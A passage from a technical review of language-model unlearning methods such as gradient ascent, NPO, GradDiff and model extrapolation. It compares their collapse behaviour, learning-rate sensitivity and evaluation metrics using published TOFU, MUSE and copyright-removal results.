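$$W = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

Under GA the weight is always 1. NPO's weight is 1 at the start, when $p = p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. With $p_{\mathrm{ref}} = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 0.40 at $p = 10^{-6}$ and about 0.002 at $p = 10^{-30}$.

Probabilities this small arise easily, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Six tokens at 0.1 each give $10^{-6}$, and thirty give $10^{-30}$. NPO therefore nearly stops pushing down the probability of a long answer while still pushing fairly hard on a short one with the same probability per token. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for every answer and NPO becomes GA.

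Zhang and colleagues proved how much difference the weight makes in a simple case. Let $d(t)$ be how far the model's logits on the $n$ forget examples have moved after $t$ steps of size $\eta$. Up to constants, which differ between the upper and lower bounds, they showed that

$$d_{\mathrm{GA}}(t) \sim \frac{\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{NPO}}(t) \sim \sqrt{n}\,\log\left(1+\frac{c\,\eta\, t}{n}\right)$$

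GA moves away at a steady rate, while NPO moves more and more slowly. This result holds for two-class logistic regression, a linear model, trained by plain gradient descent with no retain term. It also assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions, that the examples are of bounded size and nearly perpendicular to one another, and that the model starts within a bounded distance of zero. The theorem does not directly cover what happens to retained knowledge or to a language model.

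Even in this simple case, NPO never stops lowering a forget example's logit. Late in training, running for ten times as many steps lowers it by about another $2.3/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$ that is 23 units, which cuts the probability of the answer by a factor of about ten billion. Zhang and colleagues accept this. They think some divergence is probably unavoidable in unlearning and object mainly to how fast GA diverges.

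Practice also differs from the theorem because the language-model experiments used AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. If the weights of all the forget examples shrink together, AdamW largely cancels the shrinkage, and the updates stay bigger than the theorem suggests. A fading weight should therefore help most when there is also a retain term, which can dominate the updates as the forget term weakens.

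Ji and colleagues' results on the 10% TOFU split fit that reading. They ran each method for ten epochs on Llama-2-7B-chat and reported the epoch with the best forget quality, so the figures don't show how bad each run eventually got.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Retain ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $2 \times 10^{-19}$ | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| GA | $8 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.009 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
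| KL Min | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

NPO with the retain loss is clearly the best of these, although it still lost more than half of its word overlap on the retain set. NPO alone did worse than GradDiff on that measure.

Zhang and colleagues found in their runs that giving the retain loss more weight improved forget quality as well as utility, up to a weight of about 2. They guess that the retain examples preserve the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the facts. At a weight of 5, forget quality fell, perhaps because the forget term was too weak.

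### Where the removed probability goes

Probabilities must sum to one, so when the forget token loses probability, other tokens gain it. The derivatives above show that GA raises the logit of every other token $v$ in proportion to $P(v)$, so the logits of the most likely alternatives rise the most.

Suppose a model completes a sentence about someone's father with "mechanic" at 0.80, "engineer" at 0.15 and "poet" at 0.05. One ascent step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, changes these probabilities to about 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06. The probability of "engineer" grows by about a third and that of "poet" by about a fifth. The gap between them widens with every step, and eventually "engineer" has nearly all the probability.

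Lowering the probability of a whole answer shifts probability towards other answers that were already likely, and the most likely of these is often the same fact in different words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, call this shift the *squeezing effect*. They sampled a range of answers to TOFU's forget questions from the original Llama-3.2-1B and sorted them into high-, middle- and low-probability groups. Another language model then rated how close each answer was in meaning to the one being unlearned. The high-probability answers were the closest. After NPO, the model's answers were nearly as close as the high-probability group, and much closer than those of a retrained reference model.

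Li and colleagues also tracked the three groups' probabilities during unlearning. At first, both GA and NPO made the high-probability answers more likely. GA then damaged the model so badly that it lost both this pattern and its ability to answer, but the pattern persisted under NPO. Slowing the collapse can therefore leave a model that avoids the original sentence but still reveals the fact.

To fix this, Li and colleagues push down the model's own likely answers along with the forget answer. On the 10% split, the stronger version of their method scored 0.61 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.58 for NPO, 0.52 for GradDiff and 0.64 for the retrained reference.

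*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, treats some leakage into equivalent answers as a mathematical consequence of softmax. That seems too strong. Softmax guarantees only that probability removed from one answer moves to other outputs. It moves to paraphrases because they were already likely, and a method that also makes paraphrases less likely can move it elsewhere.

The same arithmetic may explain why collapsed models repeat a single word. Continued ascent concentrates probability on one token, and because contexts share weights, that token can come to dominate many contexts at once. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines collapse as a state in which one token has a probability near 1 in almost every context.

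### NPO can still collapse

*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested GA and NPO on MUSE, an unlearning benchmark that includes BBC news articles. Both methods ended in collapse, NPO later than GA. NPO hardly changed the model's predictions on the forget set at first, then unlearned for a short period before quickly breaking the model, so a user would have had to stop training during that period. The learning rates were three and ten times the one Zhang and colleagues used on TOFU, which probably made the models collapse sooner.

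Dong and colleagues also tested a small model, GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, on passages it had memorised. They measured text quality with MAUVE, which scores how closely a model's writing resembles human writing. The model scored 0.718 before unlearning. With NPO's strength set to 1, it scored 0.685, and its tendency to reproduce the memorised passages fell by almost half. Doubling the strength reduced that tendency much further, but the MAUVE score dropped to 0.026.

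Yin and colleagues found the usual ranking reversed on Llama-3.2-1B. After unlearning the 10% TOFU set, GradDiff had a utility of 0.47 and NPO had 0.30, though NPO had also forgotten somewhat more.

Other methods give training a stopping point. Dong and colleagues take the original model's logits, subtract a fixed amount from the forget token's logit, and train the model to match the resulting probabilities. Once it matches them, this loss no longer changes the model. When they raised the method's strength from 3 to 30, text quality fell from 0.674 to 0.437, a much smaller drop than NPO's. *BLADE* (2026) instead trains the model to spread its predictions on forget text more evenly. Once the spread at a token position passes a set threshold, the gradient there is exactly zero.

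### Forgetting by memorising first

Huang and colleagues avoid ascent altogether. They first train the original model to memorise the forget set even better, using ordinary training on the forget set plus a KL penalty on the retain set. Both terms have a floor at zero. They then take the change in each weight and apply it in the opposite direction:

$$w_{\mathrm{forget}} = w_0 + \alpha\,(w_0 - w_{\mathrm{mem}})$$

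The original weights are $w_0$, the memorising model's weights are $w_{\mathrm{mem}}$, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move from $w_0$ in the direction opposite to memorising. If memorising moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, then $\alpha = 4$ gives a final weight of 0.42. Huang and colleagues call this method model extrapolation, or MOX. It assumes that the model behaves roughly linearly near its original weights, so that reversing the change in weights also reverses the change in behaviour.

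The test used MUSE's news articles and Llama-2-7B. The table gives scores out of 100 for reproducing the forget text word for word, answering questions about it, and answering questions about the retain set.

| Model | Forget text, word for word | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
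| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| KL Min | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MOX, $\alpha = 1$ | 27.7 | 29.4 | 55.6 |
| MOX, $\alpha = 4$ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 54.9 |
| MOX, $\alpha = 8$ | 0.8 | 1.1 | 49.5 |

GA and NPO destroyed the model, while MOX at $\alpha = 4$ removed almost all of the forget material and barely lowered the score on the retain questions. Huang and colleagues count lower forget scores as better, but $\alpha = 1$ matches the retrained reference more closely, because at $\alpha = 4$ the model scores far lower on the news articles than a model that never trained on them. None of the settings reached the target range on a separate test of whether an outsider can tell that the articles were in the training data.

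The evidence from TOFU is weaker. In Huang and colleagues' TOFU runs, GA barely reduced utility (0.633, against 0.635 for the original model), so there was no collapse for MOX to prevent. Forget quality rose from 0.015 at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 0.063 at $\alpha = 4$, just above the passing mark, and fell back to 0.032 at $\alpha = 8$. Large values of $\alpha$ may be necessary because the model already knows the forget answers almost perfectly. The force of $1-p$ is then tiny, so extra memorising barely moves the weights.

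Huang and colleagues also prove, under several assumptions about the loss, that ordinary training converges without collapse. The proof covers the memorising model but not the unlearned model they want, which comes from a jump in the opposite direction. A large enough jump could still damage the model.

They found that MOX and NPO change the weights in similar directions, so the advantage of MOX is probably that it controls how far the weights move. Computing five versions with different values of $\alpha$ takes under five seconds, so a developer can compare several and choose one, whereas with GA or NPO the distance depends on when training stops. However, MOX requires an extra model that knows the forget set better than the original did. Dong and colleagues object to such helper models in general, because anyone who obtained one would have exactly the material that the owner wanted to remove.

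## A learning-rate sweep from no forgetting to collapse

The outcome of ascent methods depends heavily on the learning rate, so researchers usually try several rates and publish only the best run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) list all eight of their GradDiff runs on an arithmetic task. The runs range from almost no forgetting to the loss of most of what the model should have kept.

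### Eight runs on arithmetic

The model has about 300 million weights and uses a scaled-down version of Google's Gemma 2 design. Lee and colleagues trained it from scratch on English text and on arithmetic, written as both bare equations and short word problems. Addition and subtraction used whole numbers from 1 to 50, and multiplication and division used 1 to 20. They then ran GradDiff for at most ten weight updates, with multiplication and division as the forget set and addition and subtraction as the retain set.

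| Learning rate | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.8750 | 0.8675 |
| $6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.9125 | 0.8375 |
| $7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.9075 | 0.8325 |
| $8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.8150 | 0.0150 |
| $9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.7400 | 0 |
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.7475 | 0 |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.1825 | 0 |
| $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.8025 | 0.2800 |
| $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.7900 | 0.1775 |

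At the two lowest rates the model forgot almost nothing and got better at addition and subtraction, presumably because the retain term is ordinary training on them. Raising the rate from $7 \times 10^{-6}$ to $8 \times 10^{-6}$ cut forget accuracy from 83% to 1.5%, probably because gradient ascent pushes harder on a token as its probability falls, so forgetting speeds up once it starts. Ten updates at the lower rate may end just before this speed-up.

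Three runs scored zero on the forget set. Two of them kept about 74% accuracy on addition and subtraction, a moderate loss, while the third kept 18%. Forget accuracy doesn't measure this loss, so it ranks the three equally and places them all above the run at $8 \times 10^{-6}$, which kept more accuracy on addition and subtraction than any of them. Zero is still a sensible target, since a model that had never seen multiplication would rarely get a product right.

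The damage also doesn't grow steadily with the rate. At $3 \times 10^{-5}$, retain accuracy was back at 80%, and the model could still answer 28% of the multiplication and division questions. Perhaps the model collapsed early in the run, and the retain term then restored some multiplication along with the addition. GradDiff's utility on TOFU fell and recovered in a similar way. Lee and colleagues logged only the start and end of each run, so this is a guess.

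They also logged only one run per rate, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.0025, which suggests 400 test questions per score and a sampling error of about two points near 80%. Sampling error could explain the difference between 74% and 74.75%, but not the one between 18% and 80%. The log has no sample answers or English scores for these runs, so the model from the worst run clearly lost its arithmetic but may still have written readable text. The weight on the retain term is also uncertain, because the paper's formula weights both terms equally while its settings for a later comparison include a trade-off value of 15 for arithmetic.

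Other methods collapsed on this task as well. MaxEnt trains the model to spread its predictions evenly on forget text, and its loss can't fall below zero. At a rate of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ it still reduced retain accuracy to 0.5%, so a lower bound on the loss doesn't protect a model from very large steps. MaxEnt's best runs were about as good as GradDiff's best, so a table of best runs would hide that MaxEnt worked at more learning rates. Four neighbouring MaxEnt rates kept retain accuracy at 79.5% or more with forget accuracy of 5.25% or less, and only one GradDiff rate did.

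GradDiff behaved very differently when Lee and colleagues used it to remove Korean from a smaller model while retaining English. At eight learning rates from $1 \times 10^{-5}$ to $8 \times 10^{-5}$, the loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to between 30.6 and 35.1, while the loss on English started at 4.94 and never exceeded 5.08. Guessing uniformly over the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.5, so gradient ascent left the model much worse than chance at predicting Korean.

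Results can also be uneven without collapse. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) ran GradDiff on a Llama model at a fixed learning rate and varied the weight on the retain term. At weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, one of the forget scores fell from 92 to 52, 0, 4 and 56 respectively. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 1.4 points of the original 58.

### Image classifiers that broke or barely changed

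A single run per setting can't show whether a method works reliably. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models for every setting and compared them with 100 models retrained without the forget set. They used small image classifiers and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. They tested GA and descent-ascent, which is closely related to GradDiff and alternates ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

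Their measure is KLoM, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of margins. A model's margin on a picture is how much higher it scores the correct label than the others. For each picture, KLoM is the KL divergence between the distribution of margins from the 100 unlearned models and the distribution from the 100 retrained models. The researchers report the 95th percentile for each set of pictures. The estimates became stable only with about 80 models or more, so the measure takes a lot of computation.

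The original model already has a low KLoM on validation pictures, which it never trained on, and a high KLoM on the forget set. Successful unlearning has to lower KLoM on the forget set without raising it on the validation pictures.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues tried 35 combinations of settings for GA and 48 for descent-ascent on nine forget sets of 10 to 500 pictures. Most runs either stayed close to the original model or broke it. On a set of pictures with especially strong influence on the model's predictions, no run showed signs of unlearning. On another set, some descent-ascent runs improved the forget value without breaking the model, but removing 0.2% of the data took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining.

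With only ten random pictures to forget, some GA runs looked successful. The team calls this the "Ascent Forgets Illusion", because finding those runs meant choosing both the learning rate and the stopping time after seeing the scores. If each of 35 settings had an independent 3% chance of ending near the reference, there would be about a 66% chance that at least one did, and publishing only that run would make the method look reliable. Someone without retrained models to compare against couldn't tell which run to keep.

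### Why ascent can move a model the wrong way

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute these failures to correlation between the forget and retain sets. The simplest case is a forget set $F$ drawn at random from the training data. As in Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues' tests, a retrained model should be about as accurate on $F$ as on test data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that

$$P\big(|\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{test}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{F}| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2|F|\epsilon^2}$$

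With 500 forget examples, the chance of a difference of ten points or more is less than one in 10,000, so reducing a good classifier's forget accuracy to zero moves it far from the reference.

An extreme example shows how a retain term can fail to prevent this. Suppose every training example is identical and the model has a single weight $w$, with a loss of $e^{-w}$ plus a small penalty $\lambda w^2/2$ that keeps the weight from growing. Deleting some of the examples changes nothing, so retraining gives the original weight, about 1.75 when $\lambda = 0.1$. The descent-ascent objective, however, is

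$$e^{-w} - e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$$

The retain and forget losses cancel, and the minimum is at $w = 0$. The model has lost everything it learned, although the right answer was to leave the model unchanged.

Partial overlap can be just as misleading. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, 100 of them to be forgotten, one feature might appear in 200, including 10 of the 100. Deleting the 100 raises the feature's share of the data from 20% to about 21%, so a retrained model relies on it slightly more. Descent-ascent subtracts the feature's 10% share of the forget set from its 21% share of the retain set, so the model relies on it less. In the simple classifier that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues analysed, every update in such a case, including the first, moves the model further from the retrained one, so early stopping can't help.

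They also built a small example in which later training on the retain set may not repair the harm, because ascent has moved the model to a different, worse solution. These proofs cover very simple models, and it is still unknown which correlations do the most damage.

### Why some forget sets resist ascent

Yin and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in Llama models, where they credited overlap between the two sets with protecting the smaller models from collapse. Chang and Khanna's account in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) helps reconcile the two findings. They treat the loss around a fully trained model as a bowl and ask whether unlearning pushes the model out of it or lets it roll back.

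Take one direction in which the weights can move, and ignore the randomness of training. Let $\delta_k$ be the model's distance from the bottom of the bowl after $k$ updates, $\eta$ the learning rate and $a$ the share of each update given to ascent. If $h_r$ and $h_f$ are the curvatures of the retain and forget losses in that direction, then

$$\delta_{k+1} = \big[1 - \eta(1-a)h_r + \eta a h_f\big]\,\delta_k$$

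With $\eta = 0.1$, $a = 0.3$ and both curvatures equal to 2, the factor in brackets is 0.92, so the model drifts back to its starting point. If the retain loss is flat in that direction, the factor is 1.06, and a hundred updates multiply the distance from the starting point by about 340.

Chang and Khanna's theorems also account for the effect of training on small random batches. Chang and Khanna define *coherence* as the degree to which different examples curve the loss in the same directions. When coherence is high, ascent and descent largely cancel, so the model stays near its original solution. Smaller learning rates and larger batches also make that solution harder to leave.

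The theory predicts that memorised examples are easier to forget, because a model fits their quirks in directions that other examples hardly use. To test this, Chang and Khanna added random noise of three strengths to CIFAR-10 pictures, which forces a classifier to memorise more. After 450 unlearning updates, the average forget loss was 2.5 with the weakest noise, 2.9 with the middle strength and 5.6 with the strongest. The first two values are too close to tell apart, given the spread between runs.

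In this test they recorded only the loss on the forget set. They count a model as having unlearned once it leaves its original solution, but a collapsed model has also left it. The account therefore explains when ascent gets stuck better than it predicts whether a model that moves will still work.

On this reading, overlap can help the retain term counteract gradient ascent, as Yin and colleagues proposed, but if ascent still dominates, the model loses the shared abilities too. Lee and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. Korean and English text have little in common, and the model kept its English at every learning rate. Multiplication and addition share numerals and probably much of the wording of their word problems, and only a narrow range of rates removed one skill without the other. The comparison is loose, since the two experiments used models of different sizes and different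 numbers of updates.

### How far the image results carry over

A classifier can usually label a picture of a cat it has never seen, because it has learned from pictures of other cats. A language model can't work out facts about one invented author from the others, so a retrained model does as badly on the forget set as on any other author it wasn't trained on. The argument about random forget sets therefore doesn't rule out low forget accuracy on TOFU. It applies better to features that all the answers share, such as grammar and phrasing, which are also what a collapsed model loses.

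Ascent can remove a skill from a language model without breaking it, so the finding that it either breaks a model or barely changes it is too strong for language models in general. GradDiff removed Korean without harming English, and at one learning rate it removed multiplication while lowering the score on addition and subtraction by six points. Chang and Khanna's theory also implies that GA alone often stalls, but on the 5% TOFU set it quickly destroyed Llama-2. They acknowledge that word-for-word memorisation in language models may involve other mechanisms.

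The warning about choosing the best run applies fully to the arithmetic sweep. The sweep has one run per setting, compared with 100 in the image study, and its outcome changes abruptly between neighbouring learning rates.

### Comparing methods at equal retention

One safeguard is to fix the rule for choosing a run before looking at the final test. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which studies models that handle both images and text, selects runs by the average retain score minus the average forget score, computed only on training data. On the arithmetic accuracies, this difference is 0.80 for the run at $8 \times 10^{-6}$ and 0.18 for the worst run with zero forget accuracy. The rule weights forgetting and retention equally, which won't suit every purpose.

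Mavrothalassitis and colleagues recommend first measuring how far the original model is from the retrained reference. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the two are so similar that a method that barely changes the model can appear to succeed.

Even well-chosen runs are hard to rank when they preserve different amounts of the knowledge meant to be kept. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested GradDiff and NPO on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B. GradDiff lowered a word-overlap score by 6.3 points on the forget set and 1.5 on the retain set, while NPO lowered the same scores by 22.9 and 15.8. NPO may have forgotten more only because its settings were harsher.

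To compare methods, a researcher varies the strength of each one and plots forgetting against retention, as in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025). If one method forgets more at every level of retention, it is the better choice whatever the user's priorities. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much retained knowledge the user can accept losing.

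Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, avoid a new training run for every point on the curve. They mix the original weights $w_0$ with the unlearned weights $w$:

$$w_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)\,w_0 + \alpha\,w$$

If unlearning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.60, $\alpha = 0.3$ sets it to 0.53. As $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0, the model moves back towards the original, and its scores change fairly smoothly. For each method, Wang and colleagues look for the largest $\alpha$ that keeps a set share of the original retain score, 90% for Llama-2-7B and 95% for Phi-1.5. They then compare only the forget scores.

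The table shows extraction strength, the answer-completion measure, for Llama-2-7B on the 10% TOFU set. Wang and colleagues gave no unmixed scores for GradDiff.

| Method | Retain, unmixed | Forget, unmixed | Retain, mixed | Forget, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.83 | – | – |
| GA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| GradDiff | – | – | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| KL Min | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
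| NPO | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Before mixing, GA has the lowest forget score, and NPO looks much safer than KL Min. After mixing to match retention, GradDiff and KL Min both forget more than NPO, and GA loses its advantage. The match is only approximate because GA's mixed model falls short of the 90% target.

GradDiff's lead deserves some caution. Wang and colleagues tried eight values for its retain weight and tuned it on the same mixed scores they used to compare the methods. They chose a weight of 2, which gave the 0.10 in the table, while weights of 1 and 4 gave 0.29 and 0.32. The ranking also depends on the model. On Phi-1.5 with the same forget set, GradDiff and KL Min lowered the forget score only from 0.53 to 0.49, while NPO lowered it to 0.35 with slightly lower retention.

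Mixing can also repair a broken model. On the 1% set, GA reduced both of Llama-2's scores to practically zero. Mixing those weights with the original ones gave a retain score of 0.75 (0.83 before unlearning) and a forget score of 0.13 (0.80 before). Here GA had moved the weights in a useful direction but much too far. On the 5% set, GA's forget score after mixing was 0.70, compared with 0.77 originally, so there was little selective forgetting to recover.

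## Copyright removal and the damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Comparing methods at equal retention works only if the retention score reflects the damage unlearning does. Many papers measure a model's general abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A model can keep most of its MMLU score and still lose much of its ability to hold a conversation. This happened when researchers made Llama 3.1 unlearn ten books one after another.

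### Ten books, one request at a time

Copyright complaints arrive over months or years, so a model's owner may have to remove one work after another, each time from an already altered model. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*, simulated this with ten books from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright texts. *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* came first and *Pride and Prejudice* fifth.

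They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all ten books for one epoch, then had it unlearn one book per step, for one epoch each. To test the result, they cut each book into 200-token passages, gave the model the first half of a passage and measured how many words its continuation shared with the second half.

This version of GradDiff has three terms: gradient ascent on the book, with a weight of 1; a KL penalty like KL Min's, computed on other books, with a weight of 0.5; and a term that trains the model to continue the book's passages with unrelated text, also with a weight of 0.5.

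The team ran MMLU and MT-Bench after every step. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and another language model grades the written replies from 1 to 10.

| Books unlearned | GradDiff: MMLU | GradDiff: MT-Bench | GA: MMLU | GA: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.662 | 8.18 | 0.662 | 8.18 |
| 1 | 0.654 | 8.00 | 0.582 | 8.17 |
| 4 | 0.658 | 8.03 | 0.485 | 7.98 |
| 5 | 0.640 | 4.94 | 0.310 | 7.57 |
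| 7 | 0.611 | 4.14 | 0.273 | 7.71 |
| 10 | 0.608 | 4.48 | 0.200 | 7.43 |

Under GradDiff, the conversation score fell by three points at the fifth book, while MMLU fell by less than two percentage points. Someone who looked only at MMLU would have seen nothing unusual. From the sixth book on, the team used a learning rate ten times smaller, and the conversation score stayed between 4.1 and 4.6, so training at the lower rate neither repaired the damage nor added much to it.

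GA had the opposite effect, reducing the model's MMLU score by 70% but its MT-Bench score by only 9%. Dou and colleagues also average the two scores, after dividing MT-Bench by ten. On that average the original model scores 0.74, GradDiff 0.53 after ten books and GA 0.47. The average doesn't show that the two models failed in different ways.

Llama forgot very little despite the damage. On the tenth book, word overlap was 0.146 before any unlearning, 0.145 after GradDiff and 0.142 after GA. There may have been little to remove, since the model scored 0.138 on books outside the ten. A filter that blocks word sequences found in the books also left the overlap almost unchanged, which suggests that the model rarely copied long passages to begin with.

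Mistral-7B, the second model in the study, collapsed more clearly. After GradDiff on six books, its MMLU score was unchanged at 0.607, but its MT-Bench score had dropped from 7.46 to 2.68. Word overlap was about 0.02 on the unlearned books and 0.03 on the books it was supposed to keep, compared with roughly 0.15 for ordinary prose. The unlearning would look completely successful if only forget scores and MMLU were reported.

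The study also tested a simpler relative of MOX, the memorise-then-reverse method. Repeating the reversal for each book broke Llama at the ninth step, when it scored zero on MMLU and its output had almost no word overlap with any book. The team's own method changes only the weights that matter most for each book, and finished with 0.602 on MMLU and 8.02 on MT-Bench.

### Why choosing a letter can survive

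MMLU is usually scored by taking whichever of the four options the model gives the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the right answer, B, a probability of 0.70, and gives A, C and D 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. After unlearning, it gives 0.98 to the word "narratives" and only 0.012, 0.004, 0.003 and 0.001 to B, A, C and D. The answer still counts as correct because B is the highest of the four, even though the model would write "narratives" if it generated text freely. TOFU's truth ratio can miss this kind of damage too.

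Multiple-choice tests can also miss damage because their answers are so short. A multiple-choice answer takes one token, while a written reply may take 300, each depending on the ones before it. If every token has a 1% chance of sending the text off course, a one-token answer stays on course 99% of the time and a 300-token reply about 5% of the time. Dou and colleagues also put five solved examples before each MMLU question, which show a damaged model what form the answer should take.

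None of this explains why GA on Llama lowered the MMLU score but left conversation mostly intact, and the study doesn't explain it. The final MMLU score of 20% is below the 25% expected from guessing, so perhaps some answers contained no readable letter. Whatever the cause, a good conversation score can't replace a knowledge test either.

### Measuring the writing itself

*Unlearning That Lasts* keeps MMLU for comparison with older work but recommends against using it to judge utility, mainly because taking the most probable option as the model's answer favours models that can no longer write fluently. It also points out that general knowledge is a poor guide to how useful a model is in conversation. It therefore adds three other measures.

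Retain accuracy is the share of questions about related material that the model still answers correctly, as graded by another language model. The test has 100 questions not used in training, each asked in its original wording and in six paraphrases, and the score is the average over all 700 answers.

The repetitiveness score uses the model's replies to 1,000 everyday instructions. For runs of $n$ words, let $f(g)$ be the share of all runs in the text that are the particular run $g$. The entropy is

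$$H_n = -\sum_g f(g)\log_2 f(g)$$

A text with eight different word pairs, each appearing once, has a pair entropy of 3. A text that only repeats one word has a single distinct pair, so its pair entropy is 0. The score is a weighted average of the entropies for pairs and triples. Despite the name, a higher score means less repetition. Random words would also score well, so the measure detects repetition but not every kind of nonsense.

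For the win rate, a judge sees the replies of the unlearned and original models to the same instruction and grades each from 1 to 10. Ties count as half a win:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

If a tie counts as half a win, 10 wins, 20 ties and 70 losses give a win rate of 20%. An undamaged model should score about 50%. The main results use 300 instructions, so differences of a few points may be chance. The instructions are unrelated to the forget set, so replies to forget-set questions need a separate rating.

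The paper applies these measures to Less Prominent Facts (LPF), its own set of questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. Forget accuracy is measured in the worst case, so a fact counts as remembered if the model gets it right under any of 15 paraphrases, with or without other questions placed in front. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model, and JensUn is the paper's own method.

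| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | MMLU | Repetitiveness score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 637 | 50% |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 0 | 0% |
| GradDiff | 2.0 | 46.8 | 57.5 | 442 | 22% |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 50.4 | 57.7 | 101 | 10% |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 56.0 | 57.7 | 625 | 48% |

MMLU does detect the total collapse under GA, where accuracy falls to about the level of guessing. It doesn't distinguish the last three methods, which score within 0.2 points of one another but have win rates of 22%, 10% and 48%. Retain accuracy doesn't distinguish them well either. SimNPO scores higher on it than GradDiff even though its output is far more repetitive, probably because a name or a date is enough to answer the retain questions.

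### Subtracting damage from forgetting

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, adopt the same kind of worst-case forget test and combine it with retain accuracy. Let $F$ be the judge's worst-case score on the forget set and $R$ the average score on the retain set, with $F_0$ and $R_0$ the original model's scores. Then

$$\mathrm{FQ} = \max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{F}{F_0}\right), \qquad \mathrm{RD} = \max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{R}{R_0}\right), \qquad \mathrm{UQ} = \max(0,\,\mathrm{FQ}-\mathrm{RD})$$

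Forget quality (FQ), retain degradation (RD) and unlearning quality (UQ) are all given as percentages. FQ is the fall in the forget score relative to its value before unlearning. Unlike TOFU's metric of the same name, it is not a p-value and doesn't need a retrained reference model.

The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the 5% TOFU forget set. Their own method, ATWU, learns during unlearning which words in an answer carry the facts and concentrates the forget loss on those words.

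| Method | FQ | RD | UQ | MMLU | Repetitiveness score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.1 | 559 | 50.0% |
| GradDiff | 24.2 | 15.8 | 8.4 | 44.8 | 563 | 50.5% |
| NPO | 47.5 | 10.6 | 36.9 | 45.0 | 565 | 53.5% |
| JensUn | 100.0 | 97.3 | 2.7 | 45.4 | 369 | 25.0% |
| ATWU | 58.6 | 13.6 | 45.0 | 45.1 | 574 | 60.5% |

GradDiff lowered the forget score from 90.5 to 68.6, so FQ is $1 - 68.6/90.5$, or 24.2%. It lowered the retain score from 42.9 to 36.1, so RD is 15.8%. The difference is 8.4 percentage points. GradDiff did not damage the model's writing here, but it failed to remove most of the forget set.

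JensUn reduced the forget score to zero and the retain score from 42.9 to 1.1. The model could answer almost no questions about the authors it was supposed to remember, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose slightly. UQ correctly ranks JensUn below GradDiff, while FQ ranks it first.

An FQ of 100 on TOFU is suspicious in itself. *Unlearning That Lasts* points out that many TOFU questions need only a yes or a no. A model that guessed at random on ten rewordings of such a question would be right at least once 99.9% of the time, so even a model that had never seen the material would fall short of 100 if it tried to answer. A model can reach 100 only by refusing, writing nonsense or consistently picking wrong answers.

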